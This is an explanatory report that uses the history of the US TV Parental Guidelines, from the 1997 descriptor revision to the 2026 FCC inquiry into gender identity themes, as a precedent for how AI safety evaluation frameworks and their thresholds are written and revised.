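# Television ratings as a precedent for how AI safety evaluation standards are updated

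## What are the TV Parental Guidelines, and what is an AI safety evaluation standard?

The TV Parental Guidelines are the age ratings that appear in the corner of the screen at the start of most American television programmes. The television industry wrote them in 1996 and 1997, networks apply them to their own programmes, and an industry-led Monitoring Board oversees them. An AI safety evaluation standard is a set of rules that specifies which dangers to test an AI system for, how to test for them, and what results call for action. AI developers have written many of the standards now in use and, like the networks, apply them to their own products.

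### The television ratings

The ratings go back to the Telecommunications Act of 1996, in which Congress gave the television industry a year to set up a voluntary rating system before the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting regulator, could establish one itself. The industry wrote its own, and the Commission accepted it in 1998, as the FCC (2026) recounted in an April notice inviting comment on the ratings. Congress ruled out ratings based on political or religious content.

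The television industry modelled its six ratings on those for films. The table below summarises the written criteria for each rating in *The TV Parental Guidelines*, a guide for parents from the TV Parental Guidelines Monitoring Board.

| Rating | Audience | Content |
|---|---|---|
| TV-Y | All children, including those aged 2 to 6 | Nothing likely to frighten younger children |
| TV-Y7 | Children aged 7 and above | Mild fantasy violence or comedic violence |
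| TV-G | All ages, though not made specially for children | Little or no violence or sexual material; no strong language |
| TV-PG | Parents may find it unsuitable for younger children | Moderate violence, some sexual situations, infrequent coarse language, some suggestive dialogue |
| TV-14 | Many parents would find it unsuitable for under-14s | Intense violence, intense sexual situations, strong coarse language, intensely suggestive dialogue |
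| TV-MA | Adults; may be unsuitable for under-17s | Graphic violence, explicit sexual activity, crude indecent language |

Five descriptors show parents what kind of content led to a rating. V stands for violence, S for sexual situations, L for coarse language, D for suggestive dialogue (usually talk about sex) and FV for fantasy violence. FV is used only with TV-Y7. The other four start at TV-PG, and D is not used above TV-14. A descriptor's meaning depends on the rating beside it, so V means moderate violence at TV-PG and graphic violence at TV-MA. A programme's theme can also be enough for a TV-PG, although no descriptor covers themes.

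The criteria don't define the point where moderate violence becomes intense, so the person rating the programme has to judge. According to the TV Parental Guidelines Monitoring Board's *Frequently Asked Questions*, producers deciding how to rate a programme should use the category descriptions and email the Board with any questions.

News and sports are exempt from TV ratings, and advertising and most religious and home shopping programmes do not carry them. Uncut cinema films on premium channels such as HBO keep their film ratings.

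Networks and producers rate their own programmes. The Motion Picture Association, National Association of Broadcasters and NCTA, which represent film studios, broadcasters and the cable industry, describe the process in detail in their *Joint Comments* (2026), filed with the FCC in May. When a network considers a programme, executives in its standards and practices division discuss the target audience with management. They then follow the programme through concept, script, rough cut and final cut. They rate each episode separately, and only once it is finished, so episodes of the same series can have different ratings. For reruns and talk shows that local stations buy in, the distributor usually assigns the rating. The Monitoring Board reviews ratings afterwards, through complaints and random checks.

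Viewers see the rating for the first 15 seconds of a programme. Networks also encode it in the signal, where a device called the V-chip can read it. Manufacturers have built the chip into every set of 13 inches or larger since January 2000. It does nothing until a parent switches it on and chooses a password. Blocking one rating also blocks the higher ones, so a parent who blocks TV-14 also blocks TV-MA. Parents can also combine ratings and descriptors, such as blocking TV-14 programmes with a V but allowing those with only a D. The chip can't block advertisements because they have no rating. Many streaming services now offer similar controls. The V-chip can also block by any future rating system, according to the FCC's *V-Chip*, a guide for parents, so the hardware should not prevent the use of new categories.

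### The Monitoring Board

The Monitoring Board exists to make networks apply the ratings consistently. It has up to 24 seats. The heads of the three trade associations take turns as chair, and the associations appoint up to 18 members from the broadcast, cable and creative industries. The chair appoints the other five, who are public interest members, according to the TV Parental Guidelines Monitoring Board's *About Us*. An industry executive therefore picks the Board's non-industry members. The page lists Cory Gardner, the head of NCTA, as chair.

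The Board's current membership is harder to establish. In its April 2026 notice, the FCC wrote that the Board's website identified 16 bodies, but the notice named only 15. The website does list 16, and the FCC left out Call for Action, a consumer help organisation. The 16 are eight media companies, the three trade associations and five others: the American Academy of Pediatrics, the Boys & Girls Club of America, the National PTA, Call for Action and the Entertainment Industries Council. The FCC counted four trade associations funded by media companies, so it presumably included the Entertainment Industries Council among them.

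The Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC), a conservative Washington research and advocacy group, gives a different list in its *Comment on FCC Notice on TV Parental Guidelines* (2026). Its list, drawn from the Board's 2025 annual report, also has 16 bodies, but Versant Media and R2P Strategies replace Call for Action and the Entertainment Industries Council, which leaves only three public interest organisations. The filing wrongly gives 24 seats to industry alone, so its list may also contain errors.

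### Testing AI systems for danger

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or tends to do, something harmful. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international body based in China, defines it more broadly as an assessment of a system's capabilities, vulnerabilities and potential impacts. In a related practice called red teaming, people look for weaknesses in the system and ways to misuse it.

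One worry is that a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon. To assess this risk, a developer can work with biologists to write relevant questions, then compare the model's accuracy with that of experts. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, describes evaluations like this, as well as uplift trials, which examine how much access to a model helps novices.

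An evaluation standard specifies what must happen if the model does as well as the experts. Without such a rule, the result has no consequence. A standard has four layers: a list of dangers, a test for each, a threshold (the test result that triggers a response), and the required response.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is one example of a safety framework, the usual name for a developer's published policy linking evaluation results to safeguards or limits on release. It covers three types of danger, which OpenAI calls Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

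OpenAI worked through these layers in public in the summer of 2026 with a model called Astra. For cyberattacks, a model counts as Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a high-level goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, reported that internal evaluations and expert assessments could not rule out that Astra met this threshold. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model for risky actions, including during training and testing. On September 1, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first model to do so.

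Other developers define the layers differently, and some omit one. METR compared twelve published frameworks in December 2025. All twelve included safeguards on deployment, but only nine had thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and eight had conditions for halting development. The lists of dangers also varied. Meta's covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while Google DeepMind's added harmful manipulation and models that pursue goals of their own.

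Even where two developers name the same danger, their thresholds may not match. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the rules of three leading companies. OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what a model can do, whereas Google DeepMind defines its own by the additional harm expected. A single model could therefore cross OpenAI's High threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Companies also often rely on private tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a model has crossed a threshold. Much of the wording also calls for judgement. OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful" assistance, a word about as open to interpretation as "moderate" in TV-PG.

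### Who writes the AI standards

Developers started publishing safety frameworks in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and METR counted four more that had joined since. Developers also work on shared guidance through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes an emerging consensus among its member developers on core cyber thresholds and how to test for them.

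Governments and standards bodies contribute mostly through guidance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government standards body, has advised that tests of models that people could misuse should imitate the conditions in which people will probably use them, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a paper on measuring how much models help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The British Standards Institution contributed to the World Internet Conference report, which recommends setting thresholds before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse.

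Legislators have begun to make some of this compulsory. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk. According to Anterola and colleagues, that law and New York's RAISE Act count a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. Companies that sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act agree to define measurable tiers of risk. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. California's law still lets developers choose their own thresholds, much as Congress left the television criteria to the industry.

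### Three kinds of change

When people ask whether a standard has kept up, they may be asking about changes to the criteria, to a single rating, or to the procedure around them.

Changing the criteria alters the rules for every later product. The television industry did this in 1997, when it added the descriptors. In April 2025, OpenAI published *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which moved the risk of AI-driven persuasion out of the framework and left it to other policies, such as the company's restrictions on political campaigning. From then on, no result on a persuasion test could trigger a safeguard under the framework.

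A single rating can change while the criteria stay the same. Reviewers for the TV Parental Guidelines Monitoring Board found two television ratings that needed changing in 2025. The Board can also take up a rating after several complaints, if the chair calls a meeting. The network then explains its choice and the members vote. If the network loses, it can still refuse to change the rating, and the Board can then only make its view public, according to the Board's *Contact Us*. The AI counterpart is OpenAI's decision on Astra. Between August and September, the company went from being unable to rule out Critical to designating the model Critical, using the same threshold both times.

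Procedure covers how people apply the criteria and check the results. In 2020 the Monitoring Board introduced spot checks, in which four groups meet every quarter to review the ratings of randomly chosen programmes against the existing criteria. OpenAI changed its procedure in August 2026 by introducing isolated testing environments for its more capable models and promising outside testers a set of recommended security controls for the riskier evaluations. These changes did not alter what counts as Critical. Later that month, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework, so the criteria may also change.

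The television industry has corrected individual ratings and added procedures, but its criteria are almost the same as in 1997, and critics say it acts only when people complain. Will the criteria for testing AI systems be revised in the same way, and what would keep them current?

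## When have the television criteria changed, and what prompted each change?

The television industry has revised its criteria once, in July 1997, less than seven months after it announced them. Parents' groups had objected to the first version, but the industry had heard the same objections before it announced any ratings, and it gave way only under pressure from Congress. People have kept complaining since then, and the industry has not added any ratings or descriptors. This record suggests that complaints alone do not prompt changes, even if, as critics claim, the industry acts only when people complain.

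### The 1996 Act and the first ratings

President Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act on February 8, 1996. Section 551 required the industry's rules to cover sexual, violent and other indecent material, and required the industry to agree to broadcast signals containing the ratings. If the industry did not do this within a year, the FCC would set up an advisory committee and write guidelines based on the committee's recommendations, according to the FCC's *Implementation of Section 551 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996* (1998), the order that accepted the industry's system.

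The fallback was weaker than it sounds, because the members of Congress who negotiated the final text wrote that they did not intend the FCC to make anyone adopt its guidelines or rate a particular programme. The Motion Picture Association, National Association of Broadcasters and NCTA still quote that passage. Under Section 551, the industry stood to lose only its control over the wording of the criteria.

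Television executives had threatened to challenge the V-chip provision in court, according to a chronology in the trade magazine Broadcasting & Cable (1997). They dropped the threat and promised ratings at a White House meeting on February 29, 1996, because they were more worried about a possible law restricting violent programmes. Political pressure therefore prompted even the first criteria.

Jack Valenti, the head of the Motion Picture Association of America, led the group that wrote the television ratings. The group ran focus groups and a national poll, and consulted parental, medical, religious and educational organisations, according to the history on the TV Parental Guidelines Monitoring Board's website. On December 19, 1996, the industry announced six ratings based on age alone. The first network began showing them three days later, and most others followed by the end of January.

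Several of the organisations felt that Valenti had ignored them. Jeff Chester of the Center for Media Education, an advocacy group, recalled Valenti telling them "I'm listening" while the committee worked on a plan that left out their views, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Industry Watchdogs Claim Victory in TV Ratings Fight*. Valenti replied that age ratings were simple and parents already knew them from films. Studios and networks also feared losing money. Studios sell reruns to local stations, and they worried that a restrictive label on *Friends* or *Seinfeld* would stop stations showing it at five in the afternoon. Networks feared that some advertisers would avoid programmes with a violence label.

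### How the industry came to add descriptors

The first ratings showed parents that a programme might be unsuitable for children under 14, but not whether the reason was violence, sex or language. Parents' groups refused to endorse them.

The industry began to shift its position at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on February 27, 1997. The groups played a clip from *New York Undercover*, a Fox police drama rated PG, in which a boy has his throat slit. Valenti and Eddie Fritts, head of the National Association of Broadcasters, indicated that they would consider content ratings, and within a week they were discussing a revision with children's advocates.

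The FCC had asked for public comments only three weeks before the hearing. It eventually received 52 formal comments, 18 replies, 3,166 informal comments and more than 400 emails. Most of the comments expressed concern that the ratings gave no specific information about sex or violence. Nineteen organisations, including the American Medical Association and the National PTA, filed jointly on April 8, and 23 members of Congress wrote the same day. By then the industry had been negotiating for a month, so these filings can't have started the talks, though they may have helped keep them going.

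Several bills added to the pressure:

- Senator Ernest Hollings and Representative Edward Markey introduced matching bills in the two chambers. They would have made networks either give more detail about violence and sex or keep violent programmes to set hours, according to LLRX's *The TV Rating Game* (1997).
- Senator Dan Coats proposed in March that the FCC should refuse to renew a station's licence unless it used content-based ratings, as Baptist Press reported.
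- A House bill introduced on June 3 would have applied a similar condition to both new and renewed licences, according to ProPublica's *Family Television Viewing Information and Empowerment Act of 1997*.
- Senator Joseph Lieberman wanted the industry to bring back its old code of conduct, which would have affected the programmes themselves.

John McCain, who chaired the Commerce Committee, was open about using legislation to put pressure on the industry. LLRX reported in April that he was willing to press ahead with the Hollings bill to encourage the industry to act by itself, and the committee later approved it. Broadcasters depended on the government for their licences and for the terms of their move to digital broadcasting. The National Catholic Register's *Parents Stand to Benefit from New TV Ratings* put the sum at stake at tens of billions of dollars and judged that there would have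 been no deal without these threats.

In May, members of the House held a hearing in Peoria, Illinois, where many parents protested about what was on television. By June, CBS, ABC, Fox and most cable companies were willing to add the letters S, V and L, but not a scale of one to five showing how much sex, violence or bad language a programme contained. Fox threatened to accept a compromise alone. Vice President Al Gore then publicly backed the parents' groups, and the executives walked out for several days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Static Over New TV Ratings Unravels Proposed Accord*. They called Gore's support an "unwarranted intervention", as quoted in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *FCC pushes TV ratings hearings back again* (1997).

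On July 10, the two sides announced an agreement that changed the criteria by adding the five descriptors and making the wording of the categories firmer. The American Academy of Pediatrics told the FCC that removing the word "may" from the category descriptions had helped the parties to agree. Under the revised text, a TV-PG programme "contains one or more of" the listed kinds of material. The agreement also changed the procedure, giving advocates five seats on the Monitoring Board and making the on-screen icons larger.

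Gore and Valenti explained the change differently. In The White House's *Vice President Gore Announces TV Ratings Agreement*, Gore said parents had told him that age ratings were helpful but not enough. Valenti told Broadcasting & Cable, "This is something we did because we had to do it." Both accounts can be true, since parents raised the objection and Congress made it hard for the industry to ignore. The change also looked cheaper by then, because broadcasters had lost no advertising revenue after the first ratings appeared, according to the National Catholic Register.

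The advocates did not get content descriptions as detailed as they had asked for either, and the American Psychiatric Association pulled out at the last minute. The Orthodox Union (1997), which represents about 1,000 synagogues and had opposed the original ratings, also opposed the revised ones as too vague and broad.

### Evidence that came too late

The best evidence for the critics' case appeared after the agreement, in March 1998, when Joanne Cantor, a communication researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, presented the first systematic study of the guidelines. Cantor found that for most programmes, the age rating had nothing to do with whether the programme contained violence. The ratings did separate violent from non-violent children's programmes. Among general audience programmes, however, the spread of ratings was virtually identical for both (Wolff, 1998, *UW prof finds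 TV ratings don't always alert parents*), so parents could not rely on those ratings to avoid violence.

The study was part of a three-year project on television violence that the cable industry paid for, so the result went against its funder's interests. It confirmed that the parents' groups were right. But this systematic measurement came five months after the revision took effect, so it can't have prompted the change. The industry changed its criteria because of an argument and a shocking clip, backed by the threat of legislation.

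### NBC's refusal

The revised ratings started on October 1, 1997, but NBC, one of the four largest networks, did not adopt them. It kept the age ratings and sometimes added its own advisories. NBC argued that the critics wanted to dictate what it broadcast. Rosalyn Weinman, its head of broadcast standards, also thought that detailed labels would make children more eager to watch, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Parent Groups Give 'TV Ratings, the Sequel' a Better Review*. Markey wrote to the head of General Electric, NBC's owner, urging him to reconsider. McCain predicted that NBC would "go along after a while".

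NBC rated its programmes only by age, and BET, a cable network, used no ratings at all. These refusals mattered because the V-chip can only act on the information it receives. Parents could still block NBC's programmes by age rating, but they could not block those with violence while allowing those with coarse language. Because the criteria were voluntary, a company could reject a revision that the rest of the industry had accepted.

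### How long was the moratorium?

The networks wanted a promise of no further legislation in return. During the talks, one executive called the issue "a potential deal-breaker for several companies", according to the Los Angeles Times' *TV Ratings Talks Could Unravel*. McCain offered to block bills on ratings once the parents' organisations were satisfied, but would not try to stop Lieberman or others from pursuing bills on content.

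Accounts differ on how long a moratorium the industry obtained. The National Catholic Register reported that the industry expected 18 months. The Orthodox Union, in a press release on the day of the agreement, wrote that key members of both chambers had promised three years. The trade associations' own statement, attached to the FCC's *Commission Seeks Comment on Revised Industry Proposal for Rating Video Programming* (1997), mentioned only "several years".

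Broadcasting & Cable gave the most detailed account. Markey and three other House members sent the broadcasters one letter, and Billy Tauzin, who chaired the House telecommunications subcommittee, sent another. The House members promised that the House would pass no content legislation for three years. McCain offered a separate letter, which the Senate majority leader, Trent Lott, and two senior members of the Judiciary Committee also signed. The magazine did not report how long the promise in McCain's letter was to last. Five senators, including Hollings and Lieberman, refused to support any assurances.

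Three years is the best-supported figure, at least for the House, and it fits "several years" better than 18 months, which comes from a single article published about three weeks later. Individual politicians made these promises, which did not bind Congress. Hollings still planned to introduce legislation restricting violent programmes to late hours.

If the three years ran from the agreement, they ended in July 2000, only six months after the V-chip became compulsory. For most of that time, few parents could have used the descriptors to block anything.

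### The FCC's acceptance

The FCC asked for comments on the revised system in September 1997 and received 11 formal comments, two replies and two informal comments, far fewer than before. Most were supportive. It accepted the system on March 12, 1998. Congress had not defined "acceptable", so the FCC took it to mean that the ratings met both the specific requirements of Section 551 and the general aims behind it. In a footnote, it cited a dictionary that gave "merely adequate" as one sense of the word.

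The FCC rejected some objections that are still familiar. Morality in Media, a campaign group, argued that the categories had no objective and definite criteria. Other groups wanted networks to grade violence from one to five, but the FCC replied that the age rating beside a V already showed how violent a program was. It also decided that two holdouts, NBC and BET, were too few to undermine a nearly unanimous agreement.

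In the July agreement, the industry promised independent, scientific research on the ratings once the V-chip was on the market. The FCC called this commitment "an important element in the proposal" and expected the research to lead to adjustments and improvements. The Monitoring Board was also supposed to run focus groups, commission studies and consider any changes the guidelines needed. On paper, the industry had agreed to look for problems without waiting for complaints. But nobody required the industry to act on the research or set a date for it, so it was not a scheduled review, meaning a re-examination of the criteria at a date fixed in advance.

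### Have the criteria changed since?

The Monitoring Board's published history has no entries between March 1998 and April 2012, when the Board sent the FCC the results of a survey of parents. It lists further surveys in 2014, 2016, 2018 and 2020. The surveys covered whether parents knew about the ratings, used them and were satisfied with them. The history mentions no independent evaluation of the kind promised in 1997, and no new rating or descriptor.

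Other documents confirm this. In its April 2026 notice, the FCC listed the same six ratings and five descriptors it had accepted in 1998, and its quotation of the TV-Y description matches the 1998 text word for word. In June, Markey (2026), by then a senator, wrote to the FCC that the voluntary framework of 1998 "remains in place today".

The shared criteria have stayed the same since 1997, although some viewers now get more information. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner claimed that the list of descriptors had expanded since the 1990s, citing the "smoking" warnings that now appear on some old children's films, but these warnings are not part of the TV ratings. The TV Parental Guidelines Monitoring Board's *Ratings Best Practices Guidance for Streaming Services* (2026) lists smoking, suicide, domestic violence, sexual assault and nudity as subjects on which a streaming service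 "may elect" to add information. A service can therefore add such a label, leave it out or word it as it likes.

### The 2019 inquiry and the new procedures

Congress returned to the ratings in a spending law enacted on February 15, 2019, which gave the FCC 90 days to report on how well the ratings matched what was on screen and whether the Monitoring Board could deal with public concerns. Congress did not ask whether the criteria needed new categories. The Parents Television Council, an advocacy group that had long argued that the ratings were inaccurate, had called for a review shortly before the law was enacted, according to Next TV's *Congress Directs FCC to Review TV Ratings*.

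The FCC received nearly 1,800 comments. Many parents and advocates wrote that networks were giving violent or sexual programmes ratings suitable for children. The industry cited a 2018 survey in which 94% of parents were satisfied with the accuracy of the ratings. NAB and the other trade associations also pointed to the small number of complaints and said they were continuing to improve the system.

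The FCC's Media Bureau reported in May that the Board had been "insufficiently accessible and transparent to the public", as quoted in TV Technology's *FCC Unsure of TV Content Ratings Accuracy*. The Board had no working telephone number for complaints when the inquiry began, but had one by the time the Bureau reported. The Bureau could not reach a definite conclusion about the ratings' accuracy in the time available, according to Broadcasting & Cable's *FCC Can't Say if TV Content Ratings Are Accurate*. It still thought the concerns justified more checking by the Board.

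The Bureau made several suggestions, none of them binding. The Board should:

- publicise its role and explain how to complain;
- consider publishing an annual report on complaints and what came of them;
- hold at least one public meeting a year;
- consider random audits or spot checks;
- use the results, along with its surveys, to decide whether the ratings system needed changing.

A week later Tim Winter, the president of the Parents Television Council (PTC), wrote to the Board's chairman. In *PTC Calls on TV Parental Guidelines Monitoring Board to Implement Bold Improvements* (2019), Winter pointed out that he had sent the Board similar concerns and recommendations almost five years earlier and accused it of ignoring or dismissing them. Winter had an interest in telling the story this way, but the dates support him on one point, since the Board published its first annual report and started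 spot checks only after the FCC had suggested them.

The Board released that first report in January 2020 (TV Parental Guidelines Monitoring Board, *TV Parental Guidelines Releases First Annual Report*, 2020) and has published one every year since. The spot checks followed later in 2020, and each review group includes someone from a public interest organisation. Disagreements that a group and a network cannot settle go to the Board's chairman and then, if necessary, to the full Board. The trade associations described these changes to the FCC in 2026 but did not mention a public meeting. The last suggestion has not led to any change in the ratings or descriptors either. Spot checks can more easily show that a network has misapplied a rule than that a rule is missing.

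The Board extended its existing criteria to streaming without rewriting them, and it did so because of its own research. In August 2020 its survey of parents found that 84% of children were watching some programmes on streaming services, and the Board set up a task force in response. In September 2021 it published guidance on how these services should use the TV ratings, which it updated in October 2024 and July 2026. The guidance covers matters such as when to show a rating and how to treat a series bought from abroad. In the latest version, the Board also tells services that use AI tools to keep human oversight and protect the accuracy of ratings.

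### What prompted each change

The 1997 revision was a reactive revision, meaning a change to criteria made after public complaint, scandal, lawsuit or political threat. The critics are right about that, but complaints alone do not explain the change. Valenti's group heard from advocates throughout 1996 and still chose ratings based only on age. The industry was also unusually vulnerable to pressure in 1997 because the FCC had not yet accepted its system.

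Since 1998, complaints have led to new procedures but no new criteria, even when Congress took up the complaints in 2019. The Board's own research has also led to new procedures. In April 2026, the FCC began a new inquiry into gender identity themes in children's programmes, and politicians were still arguing about it in September (Jacobson, 2026, *Carr Slams D.C. Democrats Over TV Gender Identity Concerns*).

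The table lists the changes in order. One is a small name change from March 1997, for which the FCC's notice that September gave no reason.

| Date | Change | Kind | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1996 | Six age ratings and a Monitoring Board | First criteria and procedure | The 1996 Act and fear of stricter laws |
| March 1997 | TV-M becomes TV-MA | Name only | Not stated |
| July 1997, in force from October | Five descriptors and firmer category wording | Criteria | Parents' groups' objections, backed by bills in Congress |
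| July 1997 | Five advocates' seats on the Board and larger icons | Procedure | The same negotiations |
| 2019 | Working telephone line for complaints | Procedure | The FCC inquiry that Congress ordered |
| January 2020 | First annual report | Procedure | FCC suggestion after the inquiry |
| 2020 | Quarterly spot checks | Procedure | FCC suggestion after the inquiry |
| 2020 | Streaming Task Force | Procedure | The Board's survey of parents |
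| September 2021 | First streaming guidance | Procedure | The task force's work |
| October 2024 | Updated streaming guidance | Procedure | The task force's work |
| July 2026 | Further update, with a clause on AI tools | Procedure | Not stated; the FCC's 2026 inquiry was under way |

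## What content do the television guidelines leave without guidance?

In June 2021, the website Insider published a report by Abbey White on LGBTQ+ storylines that television animators had dropped under pressure. Creators, writers and directors described the TV Parental Guidelines as one source of that pressure. The report included criticism that the guidelines offered nothing on LGBTQ+ representation, that the industry rarely updated them, and that ratings changed only "in the face of complaints".

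Five years later, the FCC opened an inquiry into the same omission for nearly the opposite reason. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, was concerned that programmes rated for young children included transgender themes without notice to parents. Both complaints are about a coverage gap, meaning a kind of content or harm for which a standard has no category or guidance. AI testing has this problem too. The television guidelines also lack guidance on alcohol and tobacco, but that gap has attracted much less political attention.

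### How silence can lead a studio to cut a scene

The TV-Y criteria don't settle whether a wedding between two women affects the rating, so a network executive has to guess how parents will react.

An executive who guesses wrong risks more by approving a scene than by cutting it. If parents object to an approved scene, the network has to defend the programme's rating in public and may end up raising it. A move to TV-PG would seriously hurt a preschool series, because parents who block that rating would no longer receive the programme. If the executive cuts the scene, people outside the studio probably won't find out. The writer also can't point to a rule that protects the scene, so even an executive who thinks it suitable has a reason to remove it.

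These cuts are hard to detect. Standards executives follow a programme from its concept onwards and can object to a scene before anyone has drawn it. The Monitoring Board's spot checks cover only finished programmes, and viewers can't complain about the rating of something they never saw. So the evidence for this kind of over-caution is mostly testimony, like the accounts White collected.

The guidelines can't be the whole explanation, because other studios included LGBTQ+ characters under the same rules. Michigan Public (2021) reported that same month that an Insider database had confirmed more than 250 such characters in children's programmes. Rebecca Sugar's *Steven Universe* had already shown a wedding between two female characters. Transgender stories seem to have been harder to tell. Skwigly's *The Fear of Trans Stories in Animation* says the industry has made great progress on LGBTQ+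 representation, but describes writers so anxious about trans stories that they wondered whether to keep trying.

### What the FCC asked in 2026

On April 22, 2026, the FCC's Media Bureau published a notice asking whether parents knew that programmes rated TV-Y, TV-Y7 or TV-G might discuss or promote gender identity themes, and whether such programmes should "be rated differently or contain relevant descriptions". It also asked whether the Monitoring Board needed more faith-based members. Carr complained that the ratings flagged language, sex and violence but not these themes, according to the Washington Examiner's *FCC eyes TV ratings for transgender content in children's programs* (2026).

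Moving a programme from TV-Y to TV-PG would mark it as less suitable for younger children without telling parents why. A description would give the reason and leave the age rating unchanged.

However, the system has no obvious place for such a description. FV is the only descriptor added in 1997 that applies to children's programmes, and it goes with TV-Y7. A letter for gender identity would be the first descriptor used with TV-Y. It would mark a programme as sensitive even though the network had rated it suitable for all children.

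### The case for telling parents

Supporters of a new label start from disagreement among parents. In the Ethics and Public Policy Center's comment to the FCC, Kniffin, Morrison and colleagues (2026) accept that some parents may look for programmes with these themes while others want to avoid them. Both groups need information to choose, and the ratings don't provide it. A descriptor need not imply that anything is wrong with a programme. Parents who don't mind suggestive dialogue can already ignore the D descriptor.

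The same filing identifies a weakness in the Board's spot checks. If no category covers a theme, every programme that contains it can pass, no matter how many parents would have wanted to know about it. Kniffin and colleagues call this kind of consistency "a benchmark without meaning".

One of the center's scholars reviewed a sample of children's programmes and found no notice of LGBTQ+ themes on any of them. Nearly all the episodes were rated TV-Y or TV-G. Examples rated TV-Y include:

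- In an episode of *Muppet Babies*, Gonzo wants to wear a gown to the ball and goes disguised as a princess.
- In an episode of *Arthur*, the children's teacher marries another man. Alabama's public broadcaster refused to show it.
- *Ridley Jones*, a Netflix series for preschoolers, has a non-binary bison among its characters.

Show notes, news articles or watchdog groups had already identified these themes in the programmes the scholar picked. The sample therefore confirms that the ratings omit the subject, but it can't show how common the subject is.

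The filing also cites research on what parents want. A 2011 *Pediatrics* paper by Douglas Gentile and colleagues drew on three studies and found that parents preferred content descriptors to age labels. Mary Rice Hasson, one of its authors, also signed the filing. A 2026 survey experiment by Tania Ravaei looked at sex education in schools. Kniffin and colleagues report that parents' objections to lesbian, gay and bisexual topics did not depend on the students' age, and that assurances that the material was "age-appropriate" made little difference. If parents feel the same way about television, a descriptor would suit them better than a higher age rating, because they would still object when the child was older.

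On this account, cost is a weak reason to refuse to provide the information that some parents are asking for. Software can already tag video scene by scene, and some streaming services already label LGBTQ+ content internally, but they use those labels only to recommend it to interested viewers.

Kniffin and colleagues cite *Mahmoud v. Taylor*, a 2025 case in which the Supreme Court upheld parents' right to be notified when public schools use LGBTQ+ storybooks and to withdraw their children from those lessons. They argue that parents have the same concerns about television. But the case was about government schools, whereas networks are private companies whose programs families can turn off. The case supports the demand for labels by analogy but does not oblige a network to label anything.

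Republican politicians have made the same demand in stronger terms. *House Republicans Urge FCC to Require Create LGBTQ+ Content Labels* (Winslow, 2026) reported that forty-seven House members wrote to Carr on July 13. Their letter called for "full transparency" about "unwanted sexual content", according to Radio & Television Business Report's *House GOP Members Demand FCC-Enforced 'Gender Ideology' Warnings*. Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas wrote instead to the Monitoring Board, welcoming the FCC's inquiry but saying that the Board "also needs to act". He had first raised the matter in 2022, according to his office's *Senator Marshall Calls on TV Ratings Board* (2026).

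### The case against a label

Opponents of a gender identity label don't accept that it would be neutral information. Markey (2026), who wrote the House version of the V-chip law, argues that it would present transgender and non-binary people as something children may need protection from. The ratings already cover sex, violence and coarse language, whoever the characters are, so in a programme with none of these, the label would mark only a character's gender identity.

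Sixty-eight Democratic members of the House made a similar argument in a letter published by the Congressional Equality Caucus (2026). They compared the proposal to earlier attempts to censor television for including minorities, and cited Mississippi's ban on *Sesame Street* for showing Black and white children playing together. The comparison challenges the argument from parental choice. Some parents in Mississippi would presumably have wanted a warning about that programme too, so parents' wish to know about a theme can't be enough to justify a label, and supporters need a further reason for labelling this one.

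The members also cited research linking LGBTQ+ media representation to greater self-acceptance among young people. If labels led studios to remove LGBTQ+ characters, young viewers would lose that representation, which parents who wanted a warning might not consider a loss.

It is also hard to decide what the label would cover. Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026), in *Comments of Free Press*, a filing from a media advocacy group, use the example of *Bluey*, an Australian cartoon that was the most-watched show in the United States in 2024. In one episode, a minor character mentions his two "mums" while telling a story about a guinea pig. The FCC asked about gender identity, which would not obviously include this remark. But the Ethics and Public Policy Center's reviewer counted any gay, lesbian, bisexual, transgender or queer character, as well as same-sex marriage, so the remark would probably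 qualify. Producers who didn't know what the label covered would have a reason to leave such remarks out. Jindia and colleagues warn of this effect, which is close to what the animators described to White in 2021.

Both camps also cite evidence that doesn't quite answer the question. The 68 members cite a 2024 survey for the Monitoring Board in which 96% of parents were satisfied with the accuracy of the ratings, and another survey in which 78% of non-LGBTQ+ Americans agreed that everyone deserves to feel represented in the media. People could hold either view and still want a new descriptor.

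### What the 1996 Act allows

The FCC might have no power to create a label, even if it decided that one was a good idea. Jindia and colleagues argue that the agency's power to write guidelines ended in March 1998, when it accepted the industry's ratings, and that Congress never gave it a continuing role in supervising the Board.

The two sides also rely on different descriptions of what Congress wanted parents to know. According to the FCC's notice, Congress wanted parents to be able to block violent, sexual or other programming that they "believe is harmful to their children". Under that wording, parents decide what is harmful. Free Press and the 68 members quote the narrower provision on ratings, which covers "sexual, violent, or other indecent material", and deny that a transgender character is any of these.

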